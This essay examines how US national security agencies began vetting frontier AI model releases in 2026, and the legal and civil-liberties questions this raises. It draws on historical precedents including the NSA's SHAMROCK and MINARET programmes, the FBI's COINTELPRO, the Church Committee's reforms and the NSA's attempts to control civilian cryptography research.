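# National security agencies, civil liberties and the vetting of AI models in the United States

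## The agencies, their powers and the rights at stake

In the United States, private companies build the most capable AI models, and until 2026 the companies largely decided when to release them. That year the federal government began to share that decision, mainly through national security agencies. These agencies intercept foreign communications, license exports of sensitive technology and defend government networks. They often have to act fast and in secret, and the law gives them more room to do so than it gives drug regulators, for example.

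Suppose an agency tests a company's newly finished model and concludes that it would help an unskilled criminal break into hospitals and payment networks. The company disagrees, but the agency keeps its evidence classified because the evidence includes software flaws that haven't been fixed. Someone must decide whether the public may use the model, and everyone without a security clearance has to take that decision largely on trust.

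In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from accessing two models made by the AI company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published in the newsletter Transformer, called the government's approach "arbitrary" but agreed with Anthropic that officials should be able to block an unsafe release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, is more critical, but it also acknowledges that another administration might have done the same. The main dispute is over who decides whether to block a release, what rule they must follow, and who can correct a mistake.

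### Who does what

- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps utilities, hospitals and others defend theirs.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, decides which sensitive technologies need an export licence.
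- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in Commerce and formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers and has no power to forbid anything.
- The Treasury enforces financial sanctions, looks after the security of the banking system and, since June 2026, helps to design the government's arrangements for testing AI.
- The Pentagon buys AI for the military and can shut a supplier out of its contracts.
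- The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House cyber office, coordinates cybersecurity policy across the other bodies.

Not all of these agencies are well equipped for the work. The Brennan Center, in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), reported that CISA had lost a third of its staff. It also judged that the Treasury lacked the expertise to lead on AI risks outside banking.

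### Five ways to act on a model

President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs officials to devise a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and leaves the NSA director to determine which models exceed the secret threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the order but first gives a decent reason for the secrecy: an adversary who could read the test could work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect.

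Testing a model does not by itself bind anyone. It gives the government power over a developer only when the developer has reason to fear the consequences of a bad result. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the Commerce Department's standards institute access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for publishing the test results.

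Unlike a tester, BIS can require a licence for exports. It can publish a rule for everyone or send one company an "is-informed letter", a private notice that a named export now needs a licence. Export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so a licence requirement can cover sharing it with a foreign engineer in California. A company that cannot sort its customers by nationality may have to switch the product off for all of them.

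The Pentagon's own tool is the supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger government systems. The public can still use the model, but the developer loses government contracts.

Finally, officials can ask a developer to limit a release without legally ordering it to. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026 at the government's request, with no public order compelling it to. In the Brennan Center's reading, developers could legally release a model over the government's objections but know they might face legal and financial retaliation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) therefore described the voluntary programme as already a "de facto" licensing regime, in which companies need approval in practice though no law requires it. Axios's *Trump's shadow AI policy* likewise described case-by-case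 interventions without clear rules.

*AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, an essay in Just Security, argues, however, that large developers may like such an arrangement because they help choose the "trusted partners" who get a model early, while smaller rivals do not. If that is right, the firms best placed to challenge the arrangement have the least reason to do so. Informal pressure is also the hardest of the five to challenge in court, since it may leave no written decision to contest.

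### Where the power comes from, and how courts check it

Every government needs to give its officials some discretion, which is the freedom to choose among lawful decisions when the rules don't require a particular one. But an agency can bind a private company only with power that Congress has granted in a statute or, much more rarely, that the President holds directly under the Constitution. A presidential order is an instruction to the executive branch, so a President can use one to direct how an agency uses its existing powers, but not to create new powers over private companies.

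The Just Security essay finds that the June order invoked no statute and argues that courts would quickly have stopped a compulsory licence based on it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) favours government approval of dangerous models but also concludes that Congress would have to pass a law first. Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement in the order. He also included the usual clause that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer cannot sue merely because officials have ignored its limits.

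Where an agency does have a statutory power, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 normally governs its use. To make a rule, the agency must publish a proposal and consider the public's comments. On judicial review, a court can set aside the agency's action if it was "arbitrary" or "capricious", for instance because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicted the evidence.

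The APA's rulemaking duties do not apply to "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". Donohue (2026), in *The National Security Administrative State*, traces the argument for this exception. When Congress considered an early version of the Act in 1939, Secretary of War Harry Woodring protested that it would leave the Army in "a hopeless tangle of red tape". President Roosevelt vetoed a later bill, partly because it did not exempt civilian departments with defence work, such as Commerce and the Treasury, whose rules he thought could not be delayed. Both departments now help to vet AI, and the case for speed has probably grown stronger. Mark and Scher, who support regulating AI, worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for it.

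In 1973 the Administrative Conference (ACUS), the federal government's advisory body on procedure, proposed abolishing the exemption altogether in *Elimination of the "Military or Foreign Affairs Function" Exemption*. Congress kept it, but judges have read it narrowly. In 1995 a federal appeals court held that even the contract guards at a nuclear weapons site were too remote from a military function to fall within it. The State Department took a broader view in March 2025, declaring that all federal control over the movement of goods, data and technology across the border is a foreign affairs function. Donohue doubts that courts will accept this.

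The U.S. Code exempts BIS's export control functions, with narrow exceptions, from the APA's rulemaking requirements and judicial review. A company that receives an is-informed letter can still claim that BIS violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside its statute, but it cannot argue, as challengers ordinarily would, that the decision was arbitrary. The most forceful of the five tools therefore has the weakest ordinary check. Review is also limited elsewhere. Under *5 USC 701*, courts cannot use the APA to review a decision "committed to agency discretion by law", and the Supreme Court has held that the APA does not cover the President's own acts.

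Even when judges can review an agency's decision, they often defer to the agency's view. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on what an ambiguous statute means. Months later, an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers when it put Tornado Cash, open-source software that hides the origin of digital money, on a sanctions list. That ruling is encouraging for software developers, but Donohue points out that few national security cases ever depended on the old doctrine, and judges still defer on facts. The Supreme Court gave the classic reason in 1948, calling it "intolerable" that courts without the relevant intelligence should nullify decisions based on it. Whether a model can break into a power grid is a question of fact, so *Loper Bright* may help developers less than it first seems.

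Due process, under the Fifth Amendment, requires the government to give people notice and a fair chance to respond when it takes their liberty or property. But a remedy can take years. The Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, in 2006 while investigating links to terrorism. A court found in 2009 that the criteria were unconstitutionally vague and the notice inadequate. The government took the charity off its list in 2012, and the charity then dissolved. A frontier model can lose its commercial lead in months, so a similar remedy could come too late for its developer. It is also unsettled what legal right the developer would be losing. Mark and Scher think the due process risk to a licensing scheme is small, but advise lawmakers to say exactly when a developer becomes entitled to release a model.

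### Speech, retaliation and classification

A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before publication, and American courts presume it unconstitutional. According to Mark and Scher, the government can defend a classic prior restraint only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They expect courts to be more lenient towards a licensing scheme with proper procedures.

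All this depends on whether an AI model is speech. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Lawfare, 2024) argues that a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, are almost never anyone's expression, because no human writes or can read them. A safety limit on releasing them would then restrict what they do rather than what anyone says. Salib (2024) extends the point to outputs, arguing that a chatbot can produce countless opinions that neither its maker nor its user holds. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, replies that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and set guardrails, much as an editor does, and that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source.

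Salib and the Lawfare article, from opposing camps, both accept that the Constitution gives some protection to listeners and to tools for expression, though less than to speakers. The user's claim may therefore be stronger than the developer's. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, still considered the status of weights unclear in October 2026, but advised building speech protections into any licensing scheme anyway.

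The rule against retaliation bars officials from punishing a person or company for protected speech, even with a power they could lawfully use for another reason. But motive is hard to prove. The Center for American Progress notes that the government imposed export controls on Anthropic while fighting the company in court over military contracts. The timing raises suspicion but doesn't establish that the court dispute led to the controls.

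Classification makes such suspicions hard to settle. Officials classify information when they judge that releasing it would damage national security. Only people who have clearance and need the information may then see it. Under a 2010 rule that Donohue cites, an official who classifies something must be able to describe the expected damage in writing if someone challenges the decision.

### Whose liberties

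Developers have the claims to speech and fair procedure already described. Users have an interest in getting information and in privacy. Testing an unreleased model exposes few conversations because few customers have used it. The privacy risk comes mainly after release, once the company has stored what people typed about their medical and legal problems. The Just Security essay found it unclear whether the government's access must end when the review period does. Hickok also worries about intelligence officers getting early use of systems trained on vast amounts of data about ordinary citizens.

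The Fable 5 order showed that foreign nationals living in the United States can lose a tool they use for work or study solely because of their citizenship. They do have rights, and in 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed that Venezuelan detainees were entitled to notice and a chance to contest their removal.

The public has an interest in knowing the rules. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, wrote in October that the government had still not published its testing framework or made clear which models it covers. The Center for American Progress offers a hypothetical in which officials secretly name one political party a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other. Nobody has shown that this happened, but while the rules are unpublished, outsiders would struggle to find out if it did.

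### Vetting AI and using it

AI vetting means government testing of a model and any resulting decision about who may use it and when. An agency's own use of AI, such as sifting intercepted messages or planning an operation, is a separate activity under different law, but the same agencies do both. According to the Congressional Research Service, three days after the June order Trump directed the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff.

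The overlap makes some sense, and the argument for it is a good one, because people who break into computers as part of their job know what a dangerous hacking tool looks like. But the overlap also creates conflicts of interest. An agency that finds a model useful for espionage gains from having it before everyone else, and from any delay in repairing the flaws it finds. The Pentagon, as a customer, may want terms that a developer refuses. For example, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply chain risk.

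### Six kinds of safeguard

Congress can limit an agency's discretion in advance by statute, specifying who may act, on what findings and for how long. A court can order an agency to stop if someone affected knows enough to sue. Secret evidence does not necessarily prevent a court from reviewing the agency's action. In the law on designating foreign terrorist organisations, for example, Congress told judges to consider classified information along with the public record.

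Other oversight bodies have closer access to classified information. An internal privacy office can examine a programme before it starts, though its staff answer to the head of the agency they are examining. An inspector general also audits and investigates from inside the agency, but reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head, and can recommend changes but not impose them. The main independent board outside the agencies is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB). Its remit is counterterrorism, so it would not cover most testing of AI for hacking ability.

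Congress can also act after the fact, through hearings, budgets and compulsory disclosure. Hickok found nothing in the June order that requires giving Congress even an unclassified summary of the tests. Members who learn of a problem in a classified briefing cannot describe it to voters, so this safeguard depends on what the agencies have to publish.

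## Domestic spying and the first safeguards, 1945 to 1981

For thirty years after the Second World War, the intelligence agencies worked with few of these safeguards. President Truman created the NSA in 1952 by a top secret directive, and Congress never gave it a charter. The Senate lawyer Snider recalls in *Recollections of the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* that the two Senate committees that funded the agency each had one staff member cleared to see its budget, and that neither knew of anything that might call for oversight. In January 1975 the Senate set up a special committee under Frank Church of Idaho to investigate what the agencies had done to Americans. The Church Committee's findings, published in 1976, remain the main source on the three programmes described here.

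### What the Army asked of the telegraph companies

During World War II, military censors had access to all international telegrams and passed copies of the useful foreign ones to Army intelligence. That arrangement ended with the war. In August 1945, two Army representatives went to New York to ask the three big telegraph companies to let the Army keep copying foreign governments' messages.

According to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, ITT refused to let the Army copy its messages. A Western Union vice president agreed to the copying unless the Attorney General ruled it illegal. The Army men then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company holding out. ITT's president then agreed, on condition that the Attorney General found the plan lawful. RCA's president also wanted to hear from the Attorney General before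 committing.

The Communications Act of 1934 forbade the companies to disclose the contents of telegrams, and their own lawyers all advised against taking part. The programme, codenamed SHAMROCK, nevertheless began within weeks. The committee found no document in which Attorney General Tom Clark gave the assurance the companies wanted, and Snider, who read the Army's memoranda, wrote that the programme started without Clark's opinion.

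In December 1947, Defense Secretary James Forrestal, saying that he spoke for Truman, told ITT and RCA that their help was essential and that they would not face federal prosecution. He also warned that he could not bind his successors. Forrestal's office tried to legalize the arrangement in 1948, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amendment in closed session. But the vote was not unanimous, and the Pentagon let the bill die rather than have the Senate debate it in public. Forrestal's successor renewed the assurances in 1949. The Church Committee found no sign that the companies ever sought assurances again, although the copying of telegrams went on for another 26 years.

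The telegraph companies received no payment, and their witnesses said they had acted out of patriotism and assumed the government wanted only foreign intelligence. The companies never asked whether the NSA was reading their American customers' telegrams, and the NSA did not tell them.

At first staff had to sort paper tape by hand, so the volume of traffic gave customers some protection. RCA began storing its traffic on magnetic tape in 1963, and by 1964 the NSA could search it electronically for any name it chose. RCA and ITT handed over nearly all their international traffic, while Western Union's international company supplied much less. In the last years of the programme, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The 1945 agreement had covered foreign governments' messages, and no one renegotiated it with the companies.

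### MINARET and the watch lists

The NSA used "watch lists" of names and phrases, most of them foreign, to pick out messages. Other agencies began adding Americans' names to the lists in the early 1960s for fairly limited reasons, such as tracking business with Cuba and protecting the President.

In October 1967, as antiwar protests grew, the Army's intelligence chief asked the NSA for evidence that foreign governments were influencing American "peace" and "Black Power" groups. A senior NSA official later called the request unprecedented. Over the next six years, agencies put about 1,200 Americans on the civil disturbance list, including radicals, celebrities and ordinary protesters. The FBI supplied about 950 of the names and the Secret Service about 180, reasoning that even peaceful demonstrators might join a protest that endangered officials.

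The NSA gave the programme a written charter and the codename MINARET in July 1969. The charter covered Americans whose activities "may result in civil disturbances", whether or not they had any foreign connection. Under the charter, staff had to keep the NSA's name off the reports and leave the reports out of the numbered files, a precaution the agency did not take even with its most sensitive foreign intelligence. The NSA said it was protecting its sources and the privacy of the people concerned, but the Church Committee concluded that the agency was also hiding its part in work outside its normal mission.

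Between 1969 and 1973 the NSA sent out about 2,000 reports based on the American names. It had already destroyed its earlier reports. The committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for, or control of, the protest movements. Most of the messages were personal or concerned rallies that were already public knowledge.

A parallel operation against drug traffickers shows how useful foreign intelligence powers can be for domestic law enforcement. In 1970 the federal narcotics bureau wanted to listen to calls from New York phone booths to South America, but decided that it could not legally tap the booths. It asked the NSA to monitor the international circuits instead, which carried calls from cities all over the country. The CIA joined in late 1972 but withdrew within months, after its general counsel advised that the work was law enforcement, which the CIA's statute forbids. The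 NSA had no such statute and continued until June 1973.

A criminal prosecution helped end MINARET. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled in the *Keith* case that the government needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, even on national security grounds. It did not decide whether surveillance of foreign powers requires one. The following year, Justice Department officials preparing another case learned that the NSA had intercepted some of the defendants' messages. The official in charge had never heard of the watch lists. The government dropped the case rather than explain the lists in court. Attorney General Elliot Richardson told the NSA that the practice was legally questionable, and the agency stopped accepting Americans' names for the lists that autumn.

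No judge ruled on the watch lists, and no statute prevented a later president from restarting them. The Defense Secretary ended SHAMROCK in May 1975. The NSA said the program no longer produced much and the risk of exposure had grown.

### COINTELPRO

The FBI went beyond surveillance and tried to disrupt political groups. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) describes 2,370 approved actions between 1956 and 1971, using methods that the Bureau had developed against foreign spies. COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", first targeted the American Communist Party, after the Supreme Court made it much harder to prosecute members for their beliefs. The Bureau's original worry had some basis, because it had evidence that the party had helped Soviet espionage until the late 1940s.

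The FBI added the Socialist Workers Party in 1961, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups in 1964, "Black Nationalist" organisations in 1967 and the student "New Left" in 1968. It defined these categories loosely. One Bureau witness could define the New Left only as "more or less an attitude", and the Black Nationalist programme included Martin Luther King's nonviolent Southern Christian Leadership Conference. By the FBI's own admission, the Socialist Workers Party had never engaged in organised violence. The Bureau's grounds for acting against the party included that it openly ran candidates for office.

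Some actions were silly, such as mailing *Reader's Digest* articles to college administrators, but others were cruel or dangerous. Agents wrote anonymous letters accusing people of adultery, tried to get them fired, and falsely labelled members of violent groups as police informers. When investigators asked a section chief whether it was luck or planning that nobody had died from the false labelling, he said "it just happened that way". In a companion volume, the Church Committee found that the FBI's campaign to destroy King had violated "the law and fundamental human decency".

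The programme against the Klan stayed largely within its original list of targets and used fewer of the dangerous methods than the others did. The FBI credited this precision to its many informers in the groups it targeted. Its agents thought the programme highly effective, though the head of the COINTELPRO unit conceded that the Bureau might have managed without such techniques, but less well or less quickly.

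The FBI closed the programmes in April 1971, a month after activists stole files from one of its offices and began sending them to newspapers. The order still let agents propose similar actions case by case, and the committee identified three such actions after the closure.

### How the purposes widened

The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) found that officials across the agencies started with a limited aim, such as catching spies or preventing violence, and ended up collecting information about lawful politics. A White House aide who had coordinated a 1970 plan for more domestic spying described the risk of moving from "the kid with a bomb to the kid with a picket sign", and then to the kid with the wrong bumper sticker.

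Part of the trouble was that the agencies were searching for hidden foreign influence. Such a search has no natural end, because finding nothing may only mean that the influence is well hidden. The FBI spent more than 25 years investigating the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, for Communist connections, although according to a report from the first year, it tended to avoid them. When a field office cleared one of King's advisers, headquarters ordered it to keep investigating him because there was no substantial evidence that he was *anti*-Communist.

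Secrecy kept most of the people who might have objected from doing so. The targets didn't know, so they couldn't sue, and the telegraph companies didn't know enough to complain. At least two Attorneys General and two Defense Secretaries knew in general terms that the NSA was monitoring Americans, but none of them stopped it. The FBI gave several Attorneys General and a few members of Congress partial accounts of COINTELPRO that left out the harmful techniques, and it treated their silence as permission. One former Attorney General told the Church Committee that he had been too busy to know what the Bureau was doing, and another told it that he could not have stopped the Bureau.

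### The new safeguards

**Intelligence committees.** The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in May 1976, and the House followed in July 1977. The Senate committee's founding resolution, reprinted in the *United States Senate Manual, 107th Congress*, directs it "to oversee and make continuing studies of" intelligence activities and to propose legislation. The committees were meant to have members and staff with clearances who would question the agencies every year rather than after a scandal. A 1980 statute then required the agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed".

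The SHAMROCK inquiry had shown how much an oversight body depends on what an agency hands over. Snider interviewed NSA retirees who knew nothing about SHAMROCK, because the agency had told so few people about the program. His breakthrough came from a stray reference in CIA papers. The NSA told the committee that it had examined all its documents on SHAMROCK, but reported another file months after the committee had made its findings public.

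**The FBI guidelines.** Attorney General Edward Levi issued rules for the FBI's domestic security investigations in 1976. To open a full investigation, the FBI needed "specific and articulable facts" suggesting that a person or group was or might be involved in force or violence that broke federal law, so unpopular opinions were not enough. Preliminary inquiries had time limits, and the Justice Department reviewed full investigations each year. An early draft would have let the Attorney General authorise "preventive action" against likely violence, but the department dropped it.

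The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) requires the government to get an order from a special court for most electronic surveillance inside the United States for foreign intelligence. The Chief Justice picks the court's judges from the federal district courts. They sit in secret and normally hear only from the government, and for decades they approved nearly every application. The government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. If the target is an American, it cannot rely solely on speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects. It must also limit what it keeps and shares about Americans whose communications it collects by chance.

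Under these rules, the NSA needs a court order to target a known American in the United States by name, which it did without one under MINARET. The Attorney General can approve the interception of messages exclusively between foreign governments without a judge if it is unlikely to pick up Americans' communications. The Army originally asked the telegraph companies for messages of this kind. Companies now receive a court order or a written certification, along with protection from lawsuits, instead of a Defense Secretary's assurance. But FISA does not cover most of what the NSA collects abroad.

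Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in December 1981, governs much of the intelligence gathering that FISA does not cover. It allows agencies to collect and share information about Americans only under procedures approved by the Attorney General, and requires them to use the least intrusive method feasible. Like the AI order of June 2026, it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

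| Safeguard | Legal basis | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Senate and House intelligence committees | Resolution of each chamber | That chamber |
| Duty to keep the committees informed | Statute | Congress |
| FBI guidelines | Attorney General's authority | An Attorney General, so in practice a president |
| FISA and its court | Statute | Congress |
| Executive Order 12333 | Presidential order | The President alone |

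Presidents used their freedom to rewrite the rules. Reagan's order was the third on the subject in under six years, after Ford's and Carter's, and his Attorney General loosened the FBI guidelines in 1983. Congress considered a full legal charter for the intelligence agencies but never passed one. The Church Committee had wanted such a charter for the NSA.

### Would the limits blind the agencies?

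Many people at the time thought that the safeguards, or the investigations themselves, would damage the agencies' work. The Commission on CIA Activities within the United States, which President Ford set up in January 1975, recorded widespread alarm that exposure would seriously impair the CIA. FBI Director Clarence Kelley said that for the FBI to do less than COINTELPRO would have been "an abdication of its responsibilities". The NSA's director, General Lew Allen, testified that its monitoring had helped prevent a major terrorist attack in the United States and stop large drug shipments.

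Allen's claim is the most serious of these, but he gave no public details that would let anyone judge whether the agency had needed to put Americans on a list. An FBI intelligence official told the Church Committee that the names his Bureau supplied had yielded very little. Allen himself thought the secrecy around the reports had made them much less useful.

The committee replied that focused investigations do prevent violence and spying, and that a statute would protect legitimate intelligence work as well as rights. FISA followed that approach by letting agencies monitor an American when they had evidence and, in an emergency, begin before going to a judge. This is a good answer when the suspect is known, but a weaker one when an agency doesn't yet know whom it is looking for and so has no one to name in an application.

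Levi personally asked the committee not to publish the SHAMROCK report and objected especially to naming the three companies. Snider had privately made a similar argument, saying that exposure would bring lawsuits and discourage other companies from helping. The committee's chief counsel answered that the companies had owed their customers privacy. The committee voted to publish over Ford's objection, and lawsuits followed. But Snider, who was the CIA's inspector general when he wrote his account, concluded that companies had kept cooperating, with more lawyers involved and the agreements in writing.

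## The NSA and control of cryptography, 1977 to 2014

The NSA breaks other countries' codes and protects the US government's own communications, two jobs that can conflict. While soldiers and diplomats were the main users of codes, the conflict stayed inside the agency. In the 1970s, however, banks and computer companies began to need cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, and university researchers began to publish on it. Over the next four decades, the NSA tried to influence what cryptography civilians could publish, sell and use. Those efforts are the closest precedent for a security agency vetting civilian software.

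Traditionally, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key in advance. In 1976, three researchers in California, Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ralph Merkle, suggested an alternative called public-key cryptography, in which anyone can look up the key for scrambling a message but only the recipient holds the key for reading it. Landau describes in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* how Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT made the idea work a year later. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes the product n with a second number, a. The sender turns the message into a number m and sends the remainder from dividing m^a by n. Anyone who knows p and q can easily reverse this, but nobody then knew a fast way to work them out from n.

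### A letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a conference with papers on the new methods. He warned that presenting them might break the arms export laws, which treated cryptographic equipment and technical data about it as munitions. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts that Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. On the advice of MIT's lawyers, Rivest stopped mailing out copies of his paper. At the conference, professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal support. The government took no action, and Rivest resumed his mailings. A Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

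The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the NSA a much firmer power. If the head of a defence agency thinks that publishing an invention would be "detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep it secret. This applies even to inventors who have never worked for the government or seen its secrets. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), no court had ever reviewed whether such an order was justified. Inventors had a right to compensation, but the Pentagon had received only 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders.

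In April 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. The order gave no reason, end date or way to appeal. That month, Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a secrecy order for the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for CB and marine radio. Reason's *Data Privacy* reports that they learned only through their patent attorneys that the NSA was responsible for the order.

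The inventors protested, the press took up both cases, and the government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the Davida order a mistake by middle managers, since the material was already in print. But he had personally approved the Nicolai order after his reviewers disagreed, because he believed that when in doubt the agency should "err on the side of national security". Schneier (2021), in *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, quotes an internal history's account of the disagreement. The research staff and the people responsible for protecting American communications saw no reason to classify the scrambler, because its techniques were already public. The operations staff, who gathered intelligence, wanted the secrecy order.

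Inman then required a board of senior employees to agree before the NSA requested any more secrecy orders. By 1980 the agency had only seven in force, six of them on inventions more than forty years old. Publicity had led to this internal safeguard, but Congress did not change the statute. The Federation of American Scientists reported that 5,520 secrecy orders from all agencies were in effect in September 2014. In June 2014, an inventor received a patent he had applied for in 1977 on anti-jamming radar.

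### The Justice Department's opinion

In May 1978, the Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, considered whether the government could require scientists to get a licence before sharing cryptographic ideas with foreigners. In *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, it concluded that the existing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on sharing privately developed ideas. It thought a review before publication might be lawful if the rules were precise and the procedures fair.

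The opinion went to President Carter's science adviser, who treated it as confidential advice. The public did not see it until a House subcommittee put it in its hearing record in 1980. Inman told the subcommittee that the opinion did not bind the NSA, whose lawyers disagreed with it, and that people hire lawyers to "give you opinions that will support the positions you have taken". He could cite a 1978 appeals court ruling that upheld export controls on technical data for missile parts. But the court had upheld the controls by reading them narrowly, and the Office of Legal Counsel replied that blueprints for weapons differed from mathematical ideas.

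The State Department tried to settle the question with a newsletter in February 1980. The department exempted basic theoretical research and said publishing inside the United States needed no prior approval, but it still claimed control over "algorithms and other procedures purporting to have advanced cryptologic application", which could describe much of what the researchers were writing.

Justice Department lawyers considered the problem again when the Commerce Department proposed changes to its export rules. In *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations*, they warned that courts might well strike down a licensing requirement that covered so much speech. They also said that the government could regulate far more conduct if it punished harmful disclosures afterwards rather than requiring permission first.

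### Voluntary review

Inman made the NSA's case publicly in 1978 and 1979, ending a 25-year policy of silence. He argued that academic papers might show foreign governments how to improve their codes, or reveal principles on which American codes depended. The second worry was partly about old equipment, since a discovery that made an old machine insecure could be very expensive. Wallerstein reports that some coding machines still in use in 1982 dated from soon after World War II, and that the NSA was designing others to last until 2030.

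Inman also proposed limits on any new power to restrict publication, with better protections for authors than Davida had received. The power would cover only a small core of information, the government would carry the burden of proof, and authors would get judicial review and prompt compensation.

The American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to look for a compromise. Its nine members included Davida, several mathematicians and computer scientists, and the NSA's general counsel. The general counsel told the others they would have to take it on faith that publication could endanger national security, because the evidence was secret. They accepted this as a working assumption and voted 7–1 to consider a system of prior restraint. None of them sought a security clearance. The House Committee on Government Operations complained that by mid-September the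 public members still had not received the Justice Department's opinion. Inman had told Congress that its intelligence committee had seen documented cases of damage from publication, but he could not describe them in an open hearing.

The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it had been unable to judge the need for secrecy. In early 1981 it approved a two-year voluntary trial:

1. An author could send a manuscript to the NSA when submitting it to a journal.
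2. The NSA would promptly return it with any requests for changes, and explain them as far as secrecy allowed.
3. An author who objected could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
4. The author could publish anyway.

Davida alone dissented. He argued that researchers could not separate theory from application in computer science, and that a voluntary system might become a compulsory one. He thought the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of everyone else. An advisory panel to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid for much of the research, agreed with him that the review was unnecessary. The American Mathematical Society told its members about the NSA's requests without endorsing them. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) encouraged authors to submit papers for review but didn't check whether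 they had.

Wallerstein put the number of papers reviewed by 1982 at about 46, while Landau, writing soon afterwards, counted 35. Both reported that the NSA had raised concerns about only two, and Landau described the suggested changes as minor. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found the system still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent long-term harm to research. These accounts are fairly good evidence that voluntary review hindered researchers little, but they leave out work that people avoided or withheld. Before the trial began, an editor of the journal *Cryptologia* told the House committee that NSA contacts had kept the journal from publishing three articles, including one about breaking an obsolete cipher machine.

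Research funding gave the NSA another possible way to influence publication. In 1980 the NSF declined to fund the cryptographic part of Adleman's research, and Inman telephoned him to offer NSA money instead. Researchers feared that the NSA would classify work it paid for. After the White House intervened, both agencies continued to fund cryptography. The NSF's award to Adleman required him to report potentially classifiable results and wait up to 60 days for a review before publishing them. MIT objected to the same terms for Rivest and negotiated different wording.

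The NSA was never entirely happy with the trial review of academic manuscripts either. It feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, would slip through. The review probably came to matter less because cryptography became a product. Checking manuscripts could do little to control methods already on the market, and by 1991 RSA Data Security had sold its digital-signature technology to Apple, IBM and Microsoft, among others.

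### Who secures civilian computers?

The NSA was also helping to design civilian cryptography. In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards, part of the Commerce Department, proposed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher based on an IBM design. Its key was 56 bits long, down from 128 in IBM's original version. A Senate committee found that the NSA had persuaded IBM that a shorter key would be enough. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so an attacker would have 2^72 times fewer to try. The NSA had also advised on the cipher's substitution tables, which scramble the message, and some critics suspected the agency of hiding a weakness in them.

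The changes to the tables now appear to have made DES stronger. They protected it against differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages with a known difference and studies how that difference changes through the cipher. Academic researchers didn't publish the method until around 1990. The NSA therefore improved a civilian cipher and put up with years of suspicion, because explaining the changes would have revealed the attack. This is the best example in the NSA's favour, although the short key was a weakness. In 1977, outsiders had no good way to tell which of the agency's advice was helpful and which was harmful.

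By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used DES. It then announced that it would stop endorsing them after 1988 and promote its own classified hardware, which was incompatible with DES. Banks and other users worried about the cost of replacing their equipment.

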